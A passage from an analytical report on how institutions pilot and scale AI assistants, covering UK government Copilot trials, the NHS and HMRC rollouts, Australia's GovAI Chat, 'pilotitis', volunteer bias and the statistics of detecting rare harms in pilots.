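| Pilot now, decide later | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Wait, decide later | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

A firm that bears only half of the harm will choose differently. In the last column, it counts a harm of 0.2 instead of 0.4, so it values deploying at 0.92 and deploys, although the pilot is better when everyone's losses are counted.

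The 0.24 would be higher if the firm learned from early use how to cause less harm later, and lower if the pilot exposed faults that the firm could fix before everyone used the system. Tewari's pilot only builds skill, whereas the tests that regulators might require before a product's release are meant to reveal harm. A hospital or school needs a pilot that does both.

### Rolling out in stages

Tewari argues that a firm should know before a pilot starts which results would lead to deployment and which would end the pilot. Otherwise, the pilot can become a permanent expense.

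Suppose 2% of the letters that staff write at a benefits office contain a serious error. The office could have a few staff start drafting letters with AI, and have a colleague check a random sample without knowing which letters were drafted that way. It would decide in advance how many errors would make it stop, and move to a larger group if it found fewer.

| Stage | AI-drafted letters checked | Errors expected at the old rate | Stop at | Chance of stopping if AI has not changed the error rate | Chance of stopping if AI has doubled it |
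|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few teams | 300 | 6 | 12 | 2% | 54% |
| A whole region | 1,500 | 30 | 45 | under 1% | 98% |

The small stage would miss a doubling of serious errors almost half the time, while the larger one would nearly always detect it. The small stage is still worth running because it would reveal a much larger increase early. If AI had made serious errors five times as common, the office would expect 30 in its first 300 letters and would almost certainly stop. Passing the small stage is only weak evidence against moderate harm, so the office needs to keep checking as it expands.

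An institution also has to agree on the measure before it sees any results. In August 2026 the National Health Service (NHS) in England disputed findings that hospital software from Palantir, supplied under a £330 million contract, had made "no improvement". *NHS data counters claims* (Koopman, 2026) reports NHS data suggesting that the software had cut delays by as much as 28%. Neither finding would settle whether to stop using the software unless the two sides had first agreed which delays to count and which hospitals to compare. The Swedish mammography researchers avoided such a dispute by setting the largest acceptable rise in interval cancers in advance.

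The office also has to be able to stop in practice. It needs staff who can still write the letters themselves, so it should not cut their jobs based on the results of an early stage. People get used to a new tool quickly. Britain's Department for Business and Trade gave some staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, for about three months. When it took the licences back, some of them found it hard to go back to working without the tool, and staff with disabilities seemed to find it hardest.

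Contracts can limit how expensive suppliers make it to leave. A buyer can ask for a short term, the right to take its data away in a usable form, and notice before the supplier changes the model. It can also keep its own materials, such as test questions and error records, separate from any one supplier's product. Lichtenberg reports that Bank of America, for instance, uses a layer of software that sends simple tasks to open-weight models (which anyone can download) on its own machines and harder ones to commercial models. In Tewari's terms this raises ρ, because the bank can replace a model without rebuilding everything around it. He points out that such flexibility costs money and adds complexity. In the worked example, raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.5 lifts the firm's best result from 0.88 to 1.12, so the increase is worth up to 0.24 to the firm.

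Finally, the institution has to report what it found, including failures, if others are to gain from its pilot.

### What British departments measured

The British government ran some of the largest public pilots of AI assistants. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a trial with 20,000 government employees from the end of September to the end of December 2024. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The trial had no comparison group, so this figure relies on users' guesses about how long the same work would have taken without Copilot.

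The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, surveyed staff without licences as well as those with them. *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) covers 3,549 licence holders between October 2024 and March 2025, and compares answers from 1,716 of them with answers from 2,535 colleagues without licences. Its main finding is a saving of 19 minutes a day.

That figure is less certain than it looks. The estimate was 10 minutes with no adjustments and 11 after the researchers allowed for grade, age, sex, type of job and health. It rose to 19 only when they also allowed for interest in AI. They attribute the rise to keen users spending longer on such tasks in the first place, which hides part of the saving. This may be right, but they measured interest only in the trial's last weeks, when months with Copilot could already have changed it, and nobody had surveyed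 the staff before the trial began.

The 19 minutes is also an average over eight tasks, such as writing emails and looking for information. The estimates for each task range from 9 to 26 minutes and add up to 155, so by these estimates somebody who did all eight every day would save more than two and a half hours. That is hard to believe and suggests that people are poor judges of their own time.

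The Department for Business and Trade reached less favourable conclusions about Copilot in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), which covers 1,000 licences between October and December 2024. For one week, users kept a diary of each task they did with Copilot. If they didn't use what it produced, or had taken on the task only because they had Copilot, the researchers counted the time as lost. They found small time savings on most tasks but no evidence of higher productivity, and colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement either. Of the 300 people who answered, 22% had seen Copilot present false information as fact.

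Hill (2026), in *Why we need a Scaling State*, notes that three departments got three different results from trials of the same software, and infers that the way an organisation introduces a tool matters a great deal. It probably does, but these trials can't show it, because each team measured something different. The Department for Business and Trade warns against comparing its results with those of other departments.

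The larger gap in the evidence on harm is that the departments didn't count mistakes that reached a member of the public. They asked mostly about time, satisfaction and how good people thought their own work was. The benefits department gave no Copilot licences to staff in its Jobcentres, where a mistake could cost somebody a payment. That was prudent, but it means the trial provides almost no evidence about using Copilot there.

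### What happened after the pilots

Institutions often acted before they had the evidence. The Department for Work and Pensions gave all its staff the free version of Copilot in April 2025, the month after its trial ended and nine months before it published the results. The trial had not covered the free version, which can't search the department's own data and has weaker security features.

HMRC, the British tax authority, started with 32,000 Copilot licences in October 2025 and planned 50,000 for 2026 (Horton, 2025, *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout*). It based this on a pilot with projected savings of two million hours a year, or about 11 minutes per working day for each of 50,000 people. Staff must complete a 90-minute course before they get a licence, which is a sensible condition that takes little time.

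NHS England went from a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot with 30,000 people to a rollout for 505,000. *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* (Constantin, 2026) puts the deal at roughly £120 million, or about £240 per staff member, and reports that the trial found savings of 43 minutes per person per day. If the real saving were even a quarter of that, the rollout would easily pay for itself. But the expansion is a big jump for a health service, and time saved on paperwork doesn't show how many errors got into patients' letters.

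Australia decided to adopt an AI assistant before testing it. A government plan published in 2025 promised GovAI Chat, which runs on government-controlled systems, to all federal public service staff, according to the Department of Finance's *Introducing the APS AI Plan*. A small early trial was due in April 2026 and a wider one in July. The Department of Finance (2026) puts the cost of building and piloting the assistant, and expanding the platform behind it, at A$166.4 million over three years. The trials can still change how the tool works and how fast it spreads, but a finding that most staff don't need it would be awkward because the government has already promised it to all of them.

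The design leaves room to change supplier. By the second trial, the platform offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others, according to iTnews' *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more*. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Tools* explains that the government wants to avoid depending on one company or on a product that becomes obsolete. Participants in an earlier Australian trial of Copilot had raised the same worry about dependence.

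The pilot that changed a tool most was of Redbox, a chat assistant that the British government had built for its own staff. The Department for Business and Trade tested its version from December 2024 to March 2025 and gradually turned it into DBT Assist. According to the department's *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (2026), staff now choose between tools for particular jobs, such as checking a briefing for ministers before sending it, instead of using a blank chat window. The department made this change after concluding that the least general tools were the most useful.

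Other institutions could have used that lesson early, but the full evaluation, the Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), came out on September 28, 2026, 18 months after the trial ended. By then the government had replaced the department and shut down the original Redbox, so a school or council that had waited for the results would have been reading about a discontinued product.

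### Pilots that never end

Hill, who works at the think tank Re:State, uses the word "pilotitis" for a growing number of pilots that never change how a department works. One cause is that officials don't want to be responsible for locking their department into a supplier. Re:State proposes putting technical teams inside departments and giving them more money as they show results, which is a staged rollout of funding. The consultancy Accenture, which sells this kind of work, supported the research.

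Staff don't necessarily wait for a pilot to finish before using AI. In a 2025 Re:State survey of 1,265 civil servants, 30% used AI at work, and 59% of those at least sometimes used tools their department had not provided, which is nearly one in five of everyone surveyed. A two-year pilot covering a few hundred people therefore runs alongside wider use that nobody is supervising or evaluating.

An institution that runs pilots indefinitely also wastes what it learns from them. In the worked example, a firm that has finished its pilot and sees AI improve can gain 2.4 by deploying. If it runs another pilot instead, it gives up that gain, which is twelve times the cost of the first pilot.

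Pilots can lead to wide use. AI now helps read one in three chest X-rays in England, across 64 NHS hospital trusts, according to Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), which presents a podcast made with the consultancy KPMG. It may help that an X-ray tool does one job, so a hospital can tell whether it does that job well. A general assistant has hundreds of uses, so there is always another one to test.

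### Volunteers and rare harms

People who join a pilot are seldom typical. The benefits department handed out licences first come, first served, often through managers or colleagues' nominations. Australia invited interested staff to sign up for the first GovAI Chat trial (Department of Finance, *GovAI Chat alpha trial now open*). Volunteers may know the tool's weaknesses better than their colleagues, so a pilot can make it look safer than it will be once everyone has it. But they may also try riskier things with it. The Department for Business and Trade dealt with part of this problem by giving about 30% of its licences to randomly chosen staff. Their satisfaction didn't differ significantly from the volunteers', which is reassuring, although only about a third of licence holders returned a diary and volunteers were more likely to do so.

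Rare harms are a harder problem because even a perfectly run pilot can miss them. If a tool causes serious harm in a share r of its uses, the chance of seeing none in n uses is (1 − r)^n. This is 5% when r ≈ 3/n, so if a pilot records no serious harm in n uses, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n by the usual 95% standard.

Users in the Department for Business and Trade's pilot recorded 1,424 uses of Copilot in diaries. If none of those uses had leaked confidential information, for example, the true rate of leaks could still have been one in 475. At the diaries' pace of nearly five uses per person per week, 1,000 users could then have caused ten leaks a week. The calculation assumes that somebody would have noticed each leak, but some users admitted that they didn't check every output.

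To rule out a harm that happens once in 100,000 uses, a pilot would need about 300,000 uses with no cases. Few schools or councils could run one that large. The NHS could, but it would also be the worst affected by any harm the pilot missed. If its 505,000 staff each used Copilot ten times a day, a harm that happened once in a million uses would happen about five times a day.

A three-month pilot is too short to test for slow harms, however many people take part. The business department's researchers could not assess long-term effects, and some users worried that relying on AI would stop people developing their own skills. One had seen it used in an earlier job as "more of a crutch than a tool". A staged rollout might test for this, if the last group to get the tool waits a few years and both that group and the earlier users regularly do the same work without it.
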